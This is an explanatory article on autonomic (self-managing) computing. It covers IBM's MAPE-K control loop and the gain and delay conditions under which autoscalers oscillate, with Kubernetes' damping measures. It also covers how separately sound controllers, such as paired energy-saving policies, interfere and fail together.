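# Emergent Failures in Self-Managing Software: Lessons from Autonomic Computing for AI Agents

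## What is autonomic computing, and what did it promise?

Autonomic computing is a research programme that IBM began in 2001 to build computer systems that manage themselves according to goals people set. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, breathing and body temperature without conscious effort. A self-managing system, in IBM's sense, configures, repairs, tunes or protects itself without a person ordering each action. Most large internet services now depend on such software, although few of the engineers who run them use IBM's name for it.

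Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, introduced autonomic computing in a speech in March 2001. *Autonomic Computing*, the IBM manifesto he signed that October, named complexity as the largest obstacle facing the computer industry. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers. Hundreds of thousands of computing jobs in the United States were unfilled, and by some estimates the world would need over 200 million computing workers to support a billion people online. Horn compared the situation with the telephone network of the 1920s, when automatic switching let AT&T meet demand without running out of switchboard operators. But he thought hiring more staff would not solve the problem, because interdependent systems require decisions faster than any person can make them.

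In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi (2003) of IBM reported that companies spent between a third and a half of their computing budgets preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that operator error caused about 40 percent of outages. They did not blame the operators, who had to make decisions in seconds about systems too complicated to understand. IBM was selling a remedy, so these figures are best read as rough indications.

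Horn admitted that to make computing simpler for administrators and users, "we need to create more complex systems". The complexity would move into the infrastructure, where software would manage it out of sight.

### The four properties

Horn's manifesto listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system. IBM's researchers soon reduced them to four, and *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) is the standard account of these four.

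Self-configuration means that a system sets itself up from a statement of what people want, without instructions on how to achieve it. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (White, Hanson and colleagues, 2004) describes one way to do this. An administrator gives a new server a short goal, such as making itself available to run applications, and the address of a registry, a directory in which running components list their services. The server queries the registry for databases, contacts the ones it finds and negotiates an agreement with one of them. The database found its storage in the same way, and nobody planned the connections in advance.

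A self-healing system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults. In Kephart and Chess's example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then analyzes the log files and a map of the dependencies between modules, and infers that one of the three caused the errors. It sends a report to a software developer, who still has to write the fix.

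Self-optimization is continual adjustment to improve performance or reduce cost. A large database may have hundreds of settings that affect its speed, and few people know how to choose them. IBM's prototype data centre, Unity, applied the idea to whole servers. In the talk *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*, Kephart (2005) gave the example of a shop, a brokerage and a bank that share one pool of machines. A manager for each business estimates how much revenue the business would gain from more servers, given the payments in its service contract, and a central arbiter divides up the pool to maximize the total.

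Self-protection covers deliberate attacks and failures that spread between components faster than self-healing can contain them. Horn's example, which already existed in 2001, was a "digital immune system" against computer viruses. It detected suspicious code on one machine, sent the code to a central laboratory for analysis and distributed a cure, all without the user noticing.

### One pass through the MAPE-K loop

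IBM proposed the same mechanism for all four properties. Each managed resource, such as a disk, a database or a group of servers, gets a controller that measures the resource, decides what to do and acts. IBM called this controller an autonomic manager. In April 2003 IBM published a blueprint for building such control loops out of different vendors' products, and the design became known as the MAPE-K loop: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge. In *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, Huebscher and McCann (2008) explained that sensors supply the loop with readings such as response time and memory use, while effectors make changes as small as altering one setting or as large as adding a server.

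Suppose a shop's website runs on four servers. A load balancer, which shares out incoming requests, sends each server 250 requests a second. The owner has set one goal, that customers should wait no more than two seconds for a page. Then one of the servers fails.

In the monitoring step, the controller collects response times and checks at regular intervals whether each server is still running. The fourth server does not respond, and pages begin to load more slowly because each of the other three now handles about 333 requests a second.

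In the analysis step, the controller uses these readings to judge whether something needs to change. One missing reply might only be a lost message, so the controller waits for several. It also checks total demand, which is still 1,000 requests a second. That rules out a rush of customers, so a dead server is the likely explanation.

Next the controller plans. It estimates from past performance that one server can handle up to 280 requests a second within the two-second goal, so three servers can handle 840, which is too few, and four can handle 1,120. It therefore plans to stop sending requests to the dead server, start a replacement, copy over any data the replacement needs, and only then send it requests, because a server that receives requests before it is ready will return errors.

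Execution carries out the plan through the effectors, which here are the load balancer's controls and the system that starts new machines. All four steps share the same knowledge, which consists of the owner's goal, the list of servers, the capacity estimate and a record of earlier incidents. Once the replacement server has joined, the controller monitors it like the others, and the loop begins again.

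How much the controller decides depends on the form of its instructions, and White and colleagues distinguished three forms. An action policy prescribes a response to a condition, such as increasing the share of processor time by 5 percent if response time exceeds two seconds. A goal policy specifies only the result, such as a response time below two seconds, and the controller must work out how to achieve it. A utility function assigns a value to every possible state, so the controller also chooses which goals to pursue when it cannot meet them all. Ganek and Corbi expected customers to hand over control gradually, through five levels. At the third level, software recommends actions and staff approve them. At the fourth, the software acts on its own, and at the fifth, it follows business objectives.

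### Feedback, gain and delay

The last step of the loop changes what the first step measures next, which makes it a feedback loop. IBM's manifesto gave the example of a thermostat, which switches a furnace on and off to hold a room at a fixed temperature.

Two quantities largely determine how such a loop behaves. The first is gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to a given measured error. In the action policy above, the 5 percent figure sets the gain, so a rule that added 50 percent in response to the same slow page would have ten times the gain. High gain corrects a real problem quickly, but it also turns a small misreading into a large action.

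Delay is the time between an action and its visible effect. A replacement server for the shop might take five minutes to start. A controller that checks once a minute, and orders a server every time it finds slow pages, will have ordered five before the first one takes any load. If one was enough, it then has four too many and starts removing them, and it may remove too many. Engineers call this oscillation, meaning that the controller itself causes repeated swings above and below the desired state. Horn wrote in his manifesto that researchers still had to learn how often a system should act, how much delay it could accept, and how both would affect its stability.

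Emergent failures are harder to trace than failures in a single loop because they come from interactions between components, so nobody can find them by examining each component alone. Huebscher and McCann described a simple case, a service with one group of servers for web pages and another for the application behind them. Each group has a sensible rule for requesting more machines when responses slow down. If there aren't enough spare machines for both, neither rule determines which group gets them. An engineer who tested each group separately would find nothing wrong, so the conflict may become apparent only once the service is running.

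### What the founders expected to go wrong

Kephart and Chess wanted emergent behaviour. They expected self-management to arise at least as much from interactions between components as from the work inside each one, and they compared this to the social intelligence of an ant colony. They also warned about these interactions. In a system full of components that learn, the environment of each consists largely of the others, so they keep adapting to one another even when demand and hardware are steady. "There are no guarantees of convergence," they wrote, and components that try to optimize in such a setting must cope with "a collective mode of oscillation".

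Their evidence for this was thin. It came from Kephart's earlier work on software agents that set prices in competition with each other, not from data centres. But the argument applies wherever several controllers' actions alter one another's measurements, as they do in most data centres.

Two years later Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, made the same point about learning: "The very act of learning by one agent changes the environment" in which the other agents operate, so the process may never settle. Kephart reported that giving every component an ordinary learning algorithm sometimes works, but that researchers had little understanding of when. A more mundane difficulty on the list was that databases, storage systems and workload managers each tuned themselves by their own, often incompatible, criteria. A database might maximize the number of queries it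 answered per second while the business cared far more about some queries than others. Automatic repair was also risky, because a controller that restarts components it suspects are faulty can slow the service with needless restarts or, if its threshold for restarting is too high, leave broken components in place.

White and colleagues accepted that good components do not guarantee a good system, so they proposed a set of standard design patterns, which they had tried out in two prototypes. Kephart and Chess conceded that engineers would find it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complicated as the real one. They suggested testing new components by running them in the live system, next to established ones that did similar work.

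Kephart and Chess also thought that automation would reduce the number of human mistakes but would "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make in specifying goals". Such errors would be hard to trace because goals affect the system's behavior only indirectly. An attacker who altered a goal could cause similarly magnified harm.

In the 2005 talk, Kephart called for a theory of interacting feedback loops. The field still lacked one in 2011, when he reviewed its first decade in a conference keynote (Kephart, 2011, *Autonomic Computing*). By then the literature had grown to more than 8,000 papers. Researchers had made good progress in applying feedback control to individual components and to clusters of machines, but Kephart still considered multiple interacting loops and emergent behaviour unsolved problems. Research on how people interact with self-managing systems had always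 been rare, and by Kephart's count it had stopped in 2006.

### From research programme to cloud practice

Autoscalers are controllers that add or remove computing capacity as measured demand changes. A forerunner was on the market within three years of the manifesto. Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals* (2004) described an IBM product that tracked how long transactions took and allocated more servers when performance fell. An IBM director told the publication that customers could already reach the fourth and fifth levels of autonomy in certain parts of their infrastructure. A year later, Kephart described a fuller version called automated provisioning, which also takes servers away when another application needs them more. Amazon began offering automatic scaling to its cloud customers in 2009. By then companies could rent machines by the hour, so an autoscaler could save money every night as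 well as prevent trouble at peak times.

Engineers adopted self-healing mainly as health checks with automatic failover. A load balancer sends each server a small test request every few seconds. If a server fails a set number of these tests, the load balancer directs traffic to the servers that still respond, or to a standby. White and colleagues had recommended arranging the standby in advance so that the switch could be quick. In the MAPE-K loop, the health check does the monitoring and a very simple analysis, and the engineers have done the planning beforehand.

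Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software in 2014, combines these functions. It runs containers, which package a program with the files it needs, across many machines. An operator declares a desired state, such as four copies of a web server, and Kubernetes keeps restoring it. This declaration is effectively a goal policy. If a machine running one of the copies fails, a controller detects that only three remain and creates another, which a scheduler assigns to a healthy machine.

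Kubernetes grew out of Google's experience with its internal software and uses no code from IBM's programme, but the two research communities overlapped. Joseph Hellerstein, a former colleague of Kephart's at IBM who had worked on feedback control of web servers, was at Google by 2011 and helped run that year's International Conference on Autonomic Computing. John Wilkes, also of Google, was on the conference's steering committee.

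IBM's diagrams show one controller for each resource, while Kubernetes has many small controllers that read and write a shared record of the system's state. One keeps a set number of copies of a program running, another changes that number as load rises and falls, and a third responds when machines stop reporting. Much of the design's appeal is that engineers can understand and replace each controller separately, but the controllers still act on the same machines.

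In 2011, Kephart also noticed that companies that moved their computing to the cloud no longer managed much of it themselves, and that the work of making systems self-managing had passed to the providers. Providers such as Google and Amazon had an advantage because their machines and software were highly standardized. They also had more to lose, since an outage can stop thousands of their customers at once.

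## Why does a single self-adjusting controller oscillate?

A controller oscillates when it responds too strongly to measurements that are out of date. This can happen even when nothing is broken. Every part of the shop's controller worked as designed, and it still ordered four servers too many. With a slightly more realistic autoscaler, we can calculate when the swings begin, how long each one lasts and how to stop them.

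### A cycle of six steps

Suppose demand is constant and a service needs 100 servers to keep each one at its target load. Only 50 are running, so each carries twice its target. At every step, the autoscaler multiplies the number of servers it has ordered by the ratio of measured load to target load. Servers take one step to start or shut down.

| Step | Servers ordered | Servers running | Load ÷ target | Next order |
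|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 100 |

The autoscaler's first order, for 100 servers, is correct. But at step 1 the new servers have not started yet, so the load is still twice the target and the autoscaler doubles the order. The same delay makes it halve the order twice on the way down. Step 6 is identical to step 0, so the cycle repeats while demand stays the same. The owner pays for about 117 servers on average, more than the service needs, but still has only half the necessary capacity for a third of the time.

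### How much gain a delay allows

The rule works by multiplication, so it is easier to analyse in logarithms. Let x(k) be the logarithm of the number of servers ordered at step k, divided by the number needed. When x is zero the order is correct, and when x is positive it is too large. The rule then becomes

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - a \cdot x(k-d)$$

Here d is the delay, in steps, before an order takes effect, and a is the gain. The autoscaler multiplies the number of servers by the load ratio raised to the power a. With a gain of 1 the ratio is unchanged, while with a gain of 0.5 the autoscaler uses its square root, so it orders 41 percent more servers when the load doubles.

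The errors die out if, and only if, a lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). In *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, Matsunaga (1999) credits this theorem to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with one step of delay, about 0.618 with two, and 0.28 with five.

The case of a one-step delay can be worked out by hand. If x is multiplied by the same number, λ, at every step, the rule becomes λ² − λ + a = 0. When a is greater than 0.25, both solutions are complex numbers, so x swings above and below zero. Both have size √a, so the swings shrink if a is less than 1, grow if it is more, and stay the same size if it is exactly 1. When a is 1, each step turns the solution through 60 degrees, a sixth of a full circle, so the cycle in the table takes six steps. Matsunaga's proof also implies that a cycle at the limit takes 4d+2 steps, or ten with a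 delay of two.

The autoscaler in the table, with a gain of 1 and a delay of one step, is exactly at the limit. If the servers took two steps to start, the same rule would be well past it. Its orders would be 50, 100, 200, 400, 400, 200 and 50, then fall to about 13 and 6 before climbing again to a higher peak. Real autoscalers have a minimum and a maximum number of servers, so the system would swing between the two.

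For longer delays, the gain multiplied by the delay in steps has to stay below roughly 1.5. Engineers can run a sluggish controller more often to catch problems sooner, but each check then has to produce a smaller action. A server that takes five minutes to start is five steps late for a controller that checks every minute, but twenty steps late for one that checks every 15 seconds, so the limit on the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.08.

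Starting a server is only part of the delay. The Kubernetes autoscaler has to observe the change in the measurement, find a machine for the new copy of the program, and wait for the program to start (Kubernetes, 2026).

The formula assumes constant demand, exact measurements and a load that divides evenly between the servers. Real traffic is noisier, and a loop with a gain close to the limit can turn each disturbance into a long series of swings. Engineers therefore want a gain well below the limit.

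### Flapping around a threshold

Many autoscalers use thresholds instead of ratios, adding a server when a measurement rises too high and removing one when it falls too low. These rules can cause flapping, in which the autoscaler repeatedly adds and removes servers, even if servers start instantly. Microsoft's *Flapping in Autoscale* gives the example of one rule that adds a server at 600 or more threads (tasks in progress) and another that removes one at fewer than 600. Every possible thread count triggers one of the two rules, so the autoscaler never leaves the number of servers unchanged.

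The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for acting and for reversing the action. For example, a thermostat might start the furnace at 19 degrees and stop it at 21. But the gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the effect of one action. In another of Microsoft's examples, a single server runs at 56 percent of its processor capacity, which triggers the addition of a second server. The two then run at 28 percent each, which triggers the removal of one, and the remaining server returns to 56 percent.

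If the load on each of n servers is just above the upper threshold U, adding a server lowers it to nU/(n+1), so the lower threshold can be no higher than that. This limit is half of U when a service grows from one server to two, and 98 percent of U when it grows from 50 to 51. Small services therefore need the widest gap between the two thresholds, and an autoscaler that adds several servers at a time needs a wider gap than one that adds one at a time.

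Microsoft's autoscaler does a similar calculation before it removes a server. It estimates the load the remaining servers would carry, and if that load would immediately trigger an addition, it postpones the removal and checks again at its next run. This stops the flapping, but the owner keeps paying for a second server that is mostly idle.

### Damping and its price

Lowering the gain is the most direct way to damp an oscillation. These are the orders the autoscaler would place at three different gains, again with a one-step delay and a need for 100 servers.

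| Gain | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 71 | 100 | 119 | 119 | 109 | 100 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 59 | 71 | 81 | 88 | 93 | 96 | 98 |

At a gain of 0.5, the autoscaler overshoots by 19 percent, dips slightly and settles. At 0.25 it never overshoots, but it takes six steps to bring its order within 5 percent of the right number, and the service is short of capacity all that time. Under this rule, avoiding oscillation requires a low gain and therefore a slow response. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) cites the exact condition for avoiding oscillation, which is a gain of at most d^d/(d+1)^(d+1) for a delay of d steps. That limit is 0.25 for one step of delay and about 0.15 for two, in each case about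 a quarter of the gain at which the swings become permanent.

Hysteresis has a different drawback. The controller does nothing while the load is between the two thresholds, even if the service has a few servers too many or too few, and a wide gap between the thresholds can leave a shortage uncorrected for hours.

A cooldown is a period after each action during which the controller may not act again. It would end the six-step cycle. The autoscaler would order 100 servers, skip one step, find 100 running at their target load and stop. The cooldown has to last at least as long as the delay because, as the training guide *Autoscaling rules* explains, measurements may not change much for several minutes after a server starts or stops. But the controller can't respond to anything else during the cooldown. Suppose servers take five minutes to start and the cooldown is also five minutes. If a surge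 arrives one minute after an action, the controller can't order more servers for another four minutes, and those servers then take five minutes to start.

A minimum dwell time requires a system to stay in its current state for a set period before the controller may switch it to another. It is most useful when the controller chooses between alternatives, such as a main database and its standby, and every switch is disruptive. The drawback is that if the standby turns out to be faulty, the system has to stay on it until the time is up.

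Hysteresis can also produce a dwell time indirectly. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, uses a formula from Hespanha and Morse for a controller that switches only when an alternative is better by a fraction h. The average dwell time is ln(1+h)/(2λm), where m is the number of alternatives and λ, unrelated to the λ above, is the rate at which the controller discounts old measurements. With eight alternatives and a rate of 0.0005 per second, requiring a 10 percent improvement gives an average of about 12 seconds between switches. Goujon treats this only as an order of magnitude, because the proof assumes a linear system with limited noise. Goujon also warns that too much hysteresis can itself cause oscillation, because the controller's correction arrives late and makes the error larger.

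### What Kubernetes does

The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, the Kubernetes controller that changes the number of copies of a program, starts from the same rule as the autoscaler in the six-step example. It multiplies the current number of copies by the measured load divided by the target load, then rounds up. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies use 90 percent of their processor allowance against a target of 75 percent, so the autoscaler calculates a new total of 60.

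This rule has a gain of 1, and the autoscaler applies it every 15 seconds. If a copy takes a minute to start, the delay is four steps and the limit on the gain is about 0.35, so the rule alone would make the number of copies swing more and more widely. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes the changes that prevent this.

| Situation | Naive rule | Kubernetes by default |
|---|---|---|
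| Some copies are still starting | Multiplies all copies ordered by the load on those running | Counts the starting copies as idle when it scales up on processor use |
| Load is within 10 percent of the target | Adjusts the number anyway | Does nothing |
| Load rises | Orders the full amount at once | Adds up to 100 percent or four copies every 15 seconds, whichever is more |
| Load falls | Removes copies at the next step | Uses the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes |

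Counting the starting copies matters most for the six-step cycle. At step 1 of that example, 50 servers carry twice their target load and another 50 are starting. The naive rule doubles the total from 100 to 200. Kubernetes averages the load over all 100, counting the new ones as carrying none, and gets a ratio of 1, so it adds no more. The autoscaler can keep its high gain because this calculation accounts for the delay by including orders that have not yet taken effect. The correction depends on knowing which copies are ready. Some programs use a lot of processor time while they start, so for a copy's first five minutes Kubernetes ignores its processor readings unless the copy was ready throughout the measurement.

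The five-minute rule, which Kubernetes calls a stabilization window, would break the cycle even without that correction. If each step lasts a minute, the autoscaler would still raise its order to 200 servers, keep it there for about five minutes, and then drop it to 100. While the surplus servers were shutting down, it would briefly calculate that 50 were enough, but it would use the earlier results of 100, which would still be in the window. It would overshoot once, running 100 spare servers for several minutes, and then settle.

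By default the window applies only to reductions. This suits most services because customers notice a shortage immediately, while a surplus only costs money. Operators can also limit how much the autoscaler may change in a given time, which is a form of velocity control. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, the design proposal for these limits, includes a setting for sudden surges that lets a program grow tenfold every minute, from one copy to 1,000 in three minutes. For reductions, an operator might let the autoscaler remove at most 10 percent of the copies a minute. A program with 80 copies would then lose at most eight in the first minute, however far demand had fallen.

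The 10 percent tolerance has little effect in a small service, but in a program with 1,000 copies it could keep the autoscaler from removing nearly 100 unneeded ones. Since 2025, operators have been able to set a different tolerance for each program. According to Kubernetes' documentation, the number of copies may still keep fluctuating despite all these safeguards when the measurements are volatile.

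### Experiments on mail and web servers

Engineers who design aircraft or chemical plants use control theory to calculate a safe gain in advance. Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues observed in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems* that software engineers usually designed feedback loops ad hoc instead, and often ended up with controllers that oscillated widely or adapted too slowly.

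In *Applying Control Theory to Computing Systems*, Hellerstein, Diao and Parekh (2004) used control theory to manage the load on IBM's Domino mail server, which had problems if it processed too many requests at once. Administrators could limit only the number of connected users, not the number of requests. The same users might send few requests at lunchtime and many late in the day, so administrators kept changing the limit by hand. The researchers replaced these manual adjustments with a controller that raised or lowered the user limit at each step by a fixed gain times the difference between the desired and measured number of requests. The measurements lagged because the server logged each request only after completing it.

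The team ran the server under a standard workload and raised the target from 15 simultaneous requests to 25. With a gain of 0.1 the server approached the new target slowly, and with a gain of 1 it got there much sooner. With a gain of 5, they reported, it "oscillates wildly and never settles". (These gains convert requests into users, so they aren't comparable with the values of a above.)

They then fitted equations to the behaviour of the server and its log, and calculated what each gain should do. The key quantity is the pole, the factor by which an error shrinks at each step, which has the same role as λ in the autoscaler example. A gain of 1 gave a largest pole of about 0.8 and a settling time of about 20 steps. A gain of 0.1 gave 0.99, which implies several hundred steps. At a gain of 5 the poles were complex, as they are for an oscillating system. The calculations agreed with the measurements,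 although the test was small, with three gains on one server under one artificial workload. Calculating the effect of a gain also takes far less time than trying it out on a live system.

IBM went on to use the method in its DB2 database, which had to run backups and other maintenance while customers were using it. From version 8.1, a controller slowed the maintenance whenever it reduced performance by more than a percentage the administrator had set. Hellerstein and colleagues later applied control theory to how DB2 divides its memory, and in preliminary tests complex queries ran almost 60 percent better than with an expert's settings. Oscillation is particularly harmful here because, as Abdelzaher and colleagues explained, each time a region of memory shrinks and grows again, the database has to write data to disk and read other data back in, so it gets less work done.

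Similar evidence comes from *A Feedback Control Architecture and Design Methodology for Service Delay Guarantees*, in which Lu, Abdelzaher and colleagues modified the Apache web server, measured how it responded to changes and designed a controller from the results. The controller kept delays at the promised levels even when the workload varied considerably.

A calculated gain is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate, however. Venkatarama and Sekaran (2010), in *Regulating Response Time in an Autonomic Computing System*, simulated a web server whose controller adjusted the maximum number of requests to keep response time on target. Their model was stable only for gains between about −3.1 and 2.5, and only the negative gains were useful because admitting more requests shortened the queue. They chose −1.5, which makes each error change sign at the next step and shrink to less than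 half its size. They cautioned that the model might no longer be valid if the workload changed. There would then be no assurance that −1.5 was safe.

In *Practical Application of Control Theory to Web Services*, Abdelzaher, Lu and colleagues added other techniques to the feedback loop because a web server doesn't respond in proportion to every change and models of it are never quite accurate. Bartolini, Bongiovanni and Silvestri (2008), in *Self-\*, overload control for distributed web systems*, simulated sudden surges of traffic to compare their own method with existing ones. The existing methods they tested performed acceptably only if they were perfectly tuned and traffic was very stable. Otherwise they overreacted, and response times oscillated. A gain that engineers measured as safe is therefore safe only under similar conditions, and a second controller acting on the same servers is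 enough to change those conditions.

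## Why do controllers that work alone fail together?

Controllers that work on their own fail when run together because each changes conditions that the others' designers assumed would hold. One controller's action may alter a measurement that another relies on, or two controllers may have targets that cannot both be met. Neither problem requires a broken part, a high gain or a long delay.

In 2006 Jeffrey Mogul, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, tried to make such failures a field of study. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, he argued that engineers lacked tools to predict or diagnose these failures and would meet more of them as software became more complex and more widely distributed. *Emergent (Mis)behavior* (2010), a blog post by a programmer whose bond-allocation software kept freezing under stress, quotes the paper's definition of emergent behaviour as behaviour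 that nobody can predict by analysis "at any level simpler than that of the system as a whole". In the programmer's own case, all the threads had jammed at one piece of code that was slightly inefficient but otherwise harmless.

Mogul proposed classifying emergent misbehaviour separately by symptom and by cause. The symptoms include thrashing, in which a system spends its time moving work around instead of doing it; livelock, in which components keep responding to one another without finishing anything; unwanted synchronization, in which independent components start to act at the same moment; and oscillation. The causes include massive scale, decentralized control, misconfiguration and unexpected loads.

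One of Mogul's examples is the Ethernet capture effect. On early Ethernet networks, many computers shared a cable. If two of them transmitted at once, both stopped, waited for a random time and tried again. After each further collision, a computer doubled its range of possible waiting times, and after a success it went back to the shortest range. Suppose computers A and B both have long queues, collide once, and A goes first. At the next collision, A draws a wait of 0 or 1 time slots, while B, which has now failed twice, draws one of 0 to 3. A has a 5 in 8 chance of going first, B has a 1 in 8 chance, and otherwise they collide again. If A wins once more, its chance of going first at the following collision rises to 13 in 16. A can hold the cable for a long time, even though both computers follow a rule that engineers wrote to make sharing fair.

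Another example is London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed so much when it opened in 2000 that it closed two days later. Its designers understood footbridges and how crowds walk, but they did not foresee that people on a swaying deck would adjust their steps to its motion and so make it sway more. According to Mogul, engineers already knew of this phenomenon, but nobody had analysed it quantitatively.

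These are anecdotes, and Mogul's paper contains no experiment. In *11/3 Reviews*, written for a course at Brown University, Gomez (2009) also objected that emergent misbehaviour was hard to distinguish from an ordinary design flaw, because whoever writes software generally has a view of the whole. Often nobody has such a view of a data centre, where several teams configure controllers that other people wrote.

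Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, was also sceptical of the word "emergent" and suspected that it applies to a failure only until somebody explains it. But the slides show how verified components can still fail. Engineers check that A and B together have one required property, and that A and C together have another. Nobody checks whether something C does, such as failing, can disturb the interaction between A and B. When all three run, the property checked for A and B may no longer hold. Ten controllers form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical.

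### Two energy savers that waste energy

Two controllers that are each reasonable on their own can interfere with each other when they share a measurement. For example, suppose a service has to handle 300 units of demand and each server can handle 100 at full speed. Four servers at full speed can meet that demand with their processors busy 75 percent of the time.

Two controllers are designed to save energy. The speed controller slows the processors until they are 80 percent busy, but never below half speed. The capacity controller keeps the number of servers small and adds one only when use exceeds 75 percent. Each server that is switched on draws 150 watts plus 100 watts times the cube of its speed, where full speed is 1.

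| Servers | Speed set by the speed controller | Processor use | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (at the start) | 100% | 75% | 1,000 W |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 930 W |
| 5 | 75% | 80% | 961 W |
| 6 | 63% | 80% | 1,046 W |
| 7 | 54% | 80% | 1,158 W |
| 8 | 50% | 75% | 1,300 W |

The speed controller's first action saves 70 watts but raises processor use to 80 percent. The capacity controller treats this as a shortage of servers and adds a fifth, which lowers use to 64 percent. The speed controller then slows all five, and use returns to 80 percent. This continues until eight servers are running at half speed and drawing 30 percent more power than the original four.

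This is runaway adaptation, in which each adaptation makes the next one appear necessary. The measurement of processor use is accurate throughout. But processor use can rise either because there is more work or because the processors are slower, and the capacity controller cannot distinguish between these causes.

The final state is also hard to recognize as a failure. Nothing oscillates, customers get their pages, and processor use is at 75 percent, the capacity controller's limit. Letting that controller also remove servers would not help, because removing one would raise use to 86 percent, over the limit. The sequence ended only because the speed controller reached its minimum speed. If that minimum had been a quarter of full speed, the system would have grown to 16 servers drawing 2,425 watts.

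Either controller would have been harmless alone. The capacity controller would have left the four servers as they were, and the speed controller would have stopped at 930 watts. Lowering the speed controller's target from 80 to 70 percent would remove the conflict, because the speed controller would then never push server use above the capacity controller's limit. But whoever set the two targets would have had to know about both controllers to make that change.

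### The same conflict in a server farm

Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating Adaptive Components*, studied two policies in a web server farm. One switched off unneeded machines, and the other lowered the voltage and speed of the processors. Each saved energy by itself, but together they increased consumption.

The team's method for predicting such conflicts, adaptation graph analysis, requires only the direction of each effect. An engineer draws an arrow from one quantity to another and marks it plus if they rise and fall together, or minus if one falls when the other rises. In the calculation above, more servers lower processor use (minus), lower use leads to lower speed (plus), lower speed raises use (minus), and higher use leads to more servers (plus). The two minuses cancel, so a change comes back around the loop as a further change in the same direction. Each controller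 on its own forms a loop with only one minus, so that loop corrects itself. The graph shows that a conflict is possible but doesn't estimate its size.

To resolve the conflict, Heo and colleagues had the policies choose their settings jointly, which they called co-adaptation. The six settings were the number of machines and the processor speed in each of the farm's three tiers. Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues (2008) explain in *Introduction to Control Theory* that the method compares neighbouring combinations of settings and moves to the one that brings the greatest improvement within the constraints. In the example, it would stop at four servers and 930 watts, because a fifth server at 75 percent speed would raise consumption to 961 watts.

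Two other groups kept their controllers separate. In *Coordinating Multiple Autonomic Managers to Achieve Specified Power-Performance Tradeoffs* (2007), Kephart and colleagues at IBM used one manager for performance and another for power. They linked the two with a joint utility function that assigned a single value to each combination of response time and power consumption. Saving power therefore increased utility only if the saving was worth more than the delay it caused.

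Raghavendra and colleagues (2008), in *No "Power" Struggles*, studied five kinds of controller at Hewlett-Packard. One matched each server's speed to its load. Three enforced power limits, for a single server, an enclosure of servers and a larger group. The fifth moved virtual machines so that idle servers could shut down. Without coordination, a power limiter might slow a hot server, which would raise its processor use and cause the speed controller to speed it up again, past the limit. In the researchers' design, the limiter adjusts the speed controller's target for processor use instead of the speed itself, so only one controller sets the speed. They tested the design in simulations driven by records from 180 servers at nine companies. The records provided a broad sample of workloads, but the simulations did not test the design on live machines.

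The main drawback of using coordination as a safeguard is that all three designs need someone who knows which controllers are running and can change how they work.

### When a joint equilibrium is unstable

We can analyse conflicts between controllers in much the same way as the single oscillating loop. Suppose controller A chooses a setting x and controller B chooses a setting y. A would settle on f(y) if y stayed fixed, and B would settle on g(x) if x stayed fixed. A joint equilibrium is a pair of settings at which neither controller makes further changes.

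Now let something disturb x by a small error e. B responds by moving y by g′e, where g′ is the slope of its response near the equilibrium. A then responds to B, and the error in x becomes f′g′e. After k rounds it is

$$e_k = (f'g')^k \, e_0$$

The error dies out if the absolute value of the product of the two slopes is less than one, and the joint equilibrium is unstable if it is greater than one.

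Suppose controller A moves half a unit for every unit that controller B moves, and B moves three units for every unit that A moves. The product of the two responses is 1.5, so an error of 1 grows to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. If B moved only one unit, the product would be 0.5 and the error would halve in each round. The team responsible for A could measure A's response perfectly and still not know whether errors would grow or shrink, because that also depends on B's response.

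The sign of the product determines what the instability looks like. When it is negative, the error changes sign in each round, so the settings swing back and forth. When it is positive, which includes two negative slopes, the settings drift further in one direction until one reaches a limit.

Lowering the gain can stop the swings but not the drift. Suppose both controllers move at the same time, and each covers a fraction a of the distance to the setting it would choose. With a slope product of −3, the swings die out as long as a is below 2/(1+3), or one half. With a product above +1, lowering a slows the drift but never stops it.

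The two energy savers are a borderline case. In logarithms, both of their slopes are −1, so the product is exactly 1. If the number of servers rises by a small percentage, the speed controller lowers the speed by nearly the same percentage, and if the speed drops, the capacity controller adds servers in the same proportion. But the speed controller aims for a total capacity of 375 units, while the capacity controller aims for at least 400. No combination of servers and speed satisfies both, so the settings drift until the speed controller reaches its minimum speed and stops responding. Its slope is then zero, and the system comes to rest.

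Responses that are negligible individually can add up when there are many controllers. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) examines systems in which programs choose their own resources without central control, using delayed status reports. Suppose 60 programs use one server and 40 use another, and each program switches if the last report showed that its own server was busier. One program switching would make almost no difference, but all 60 switch, leaving 100 programs on one server and none on the other. After the next report, all 100 move to the empty one.

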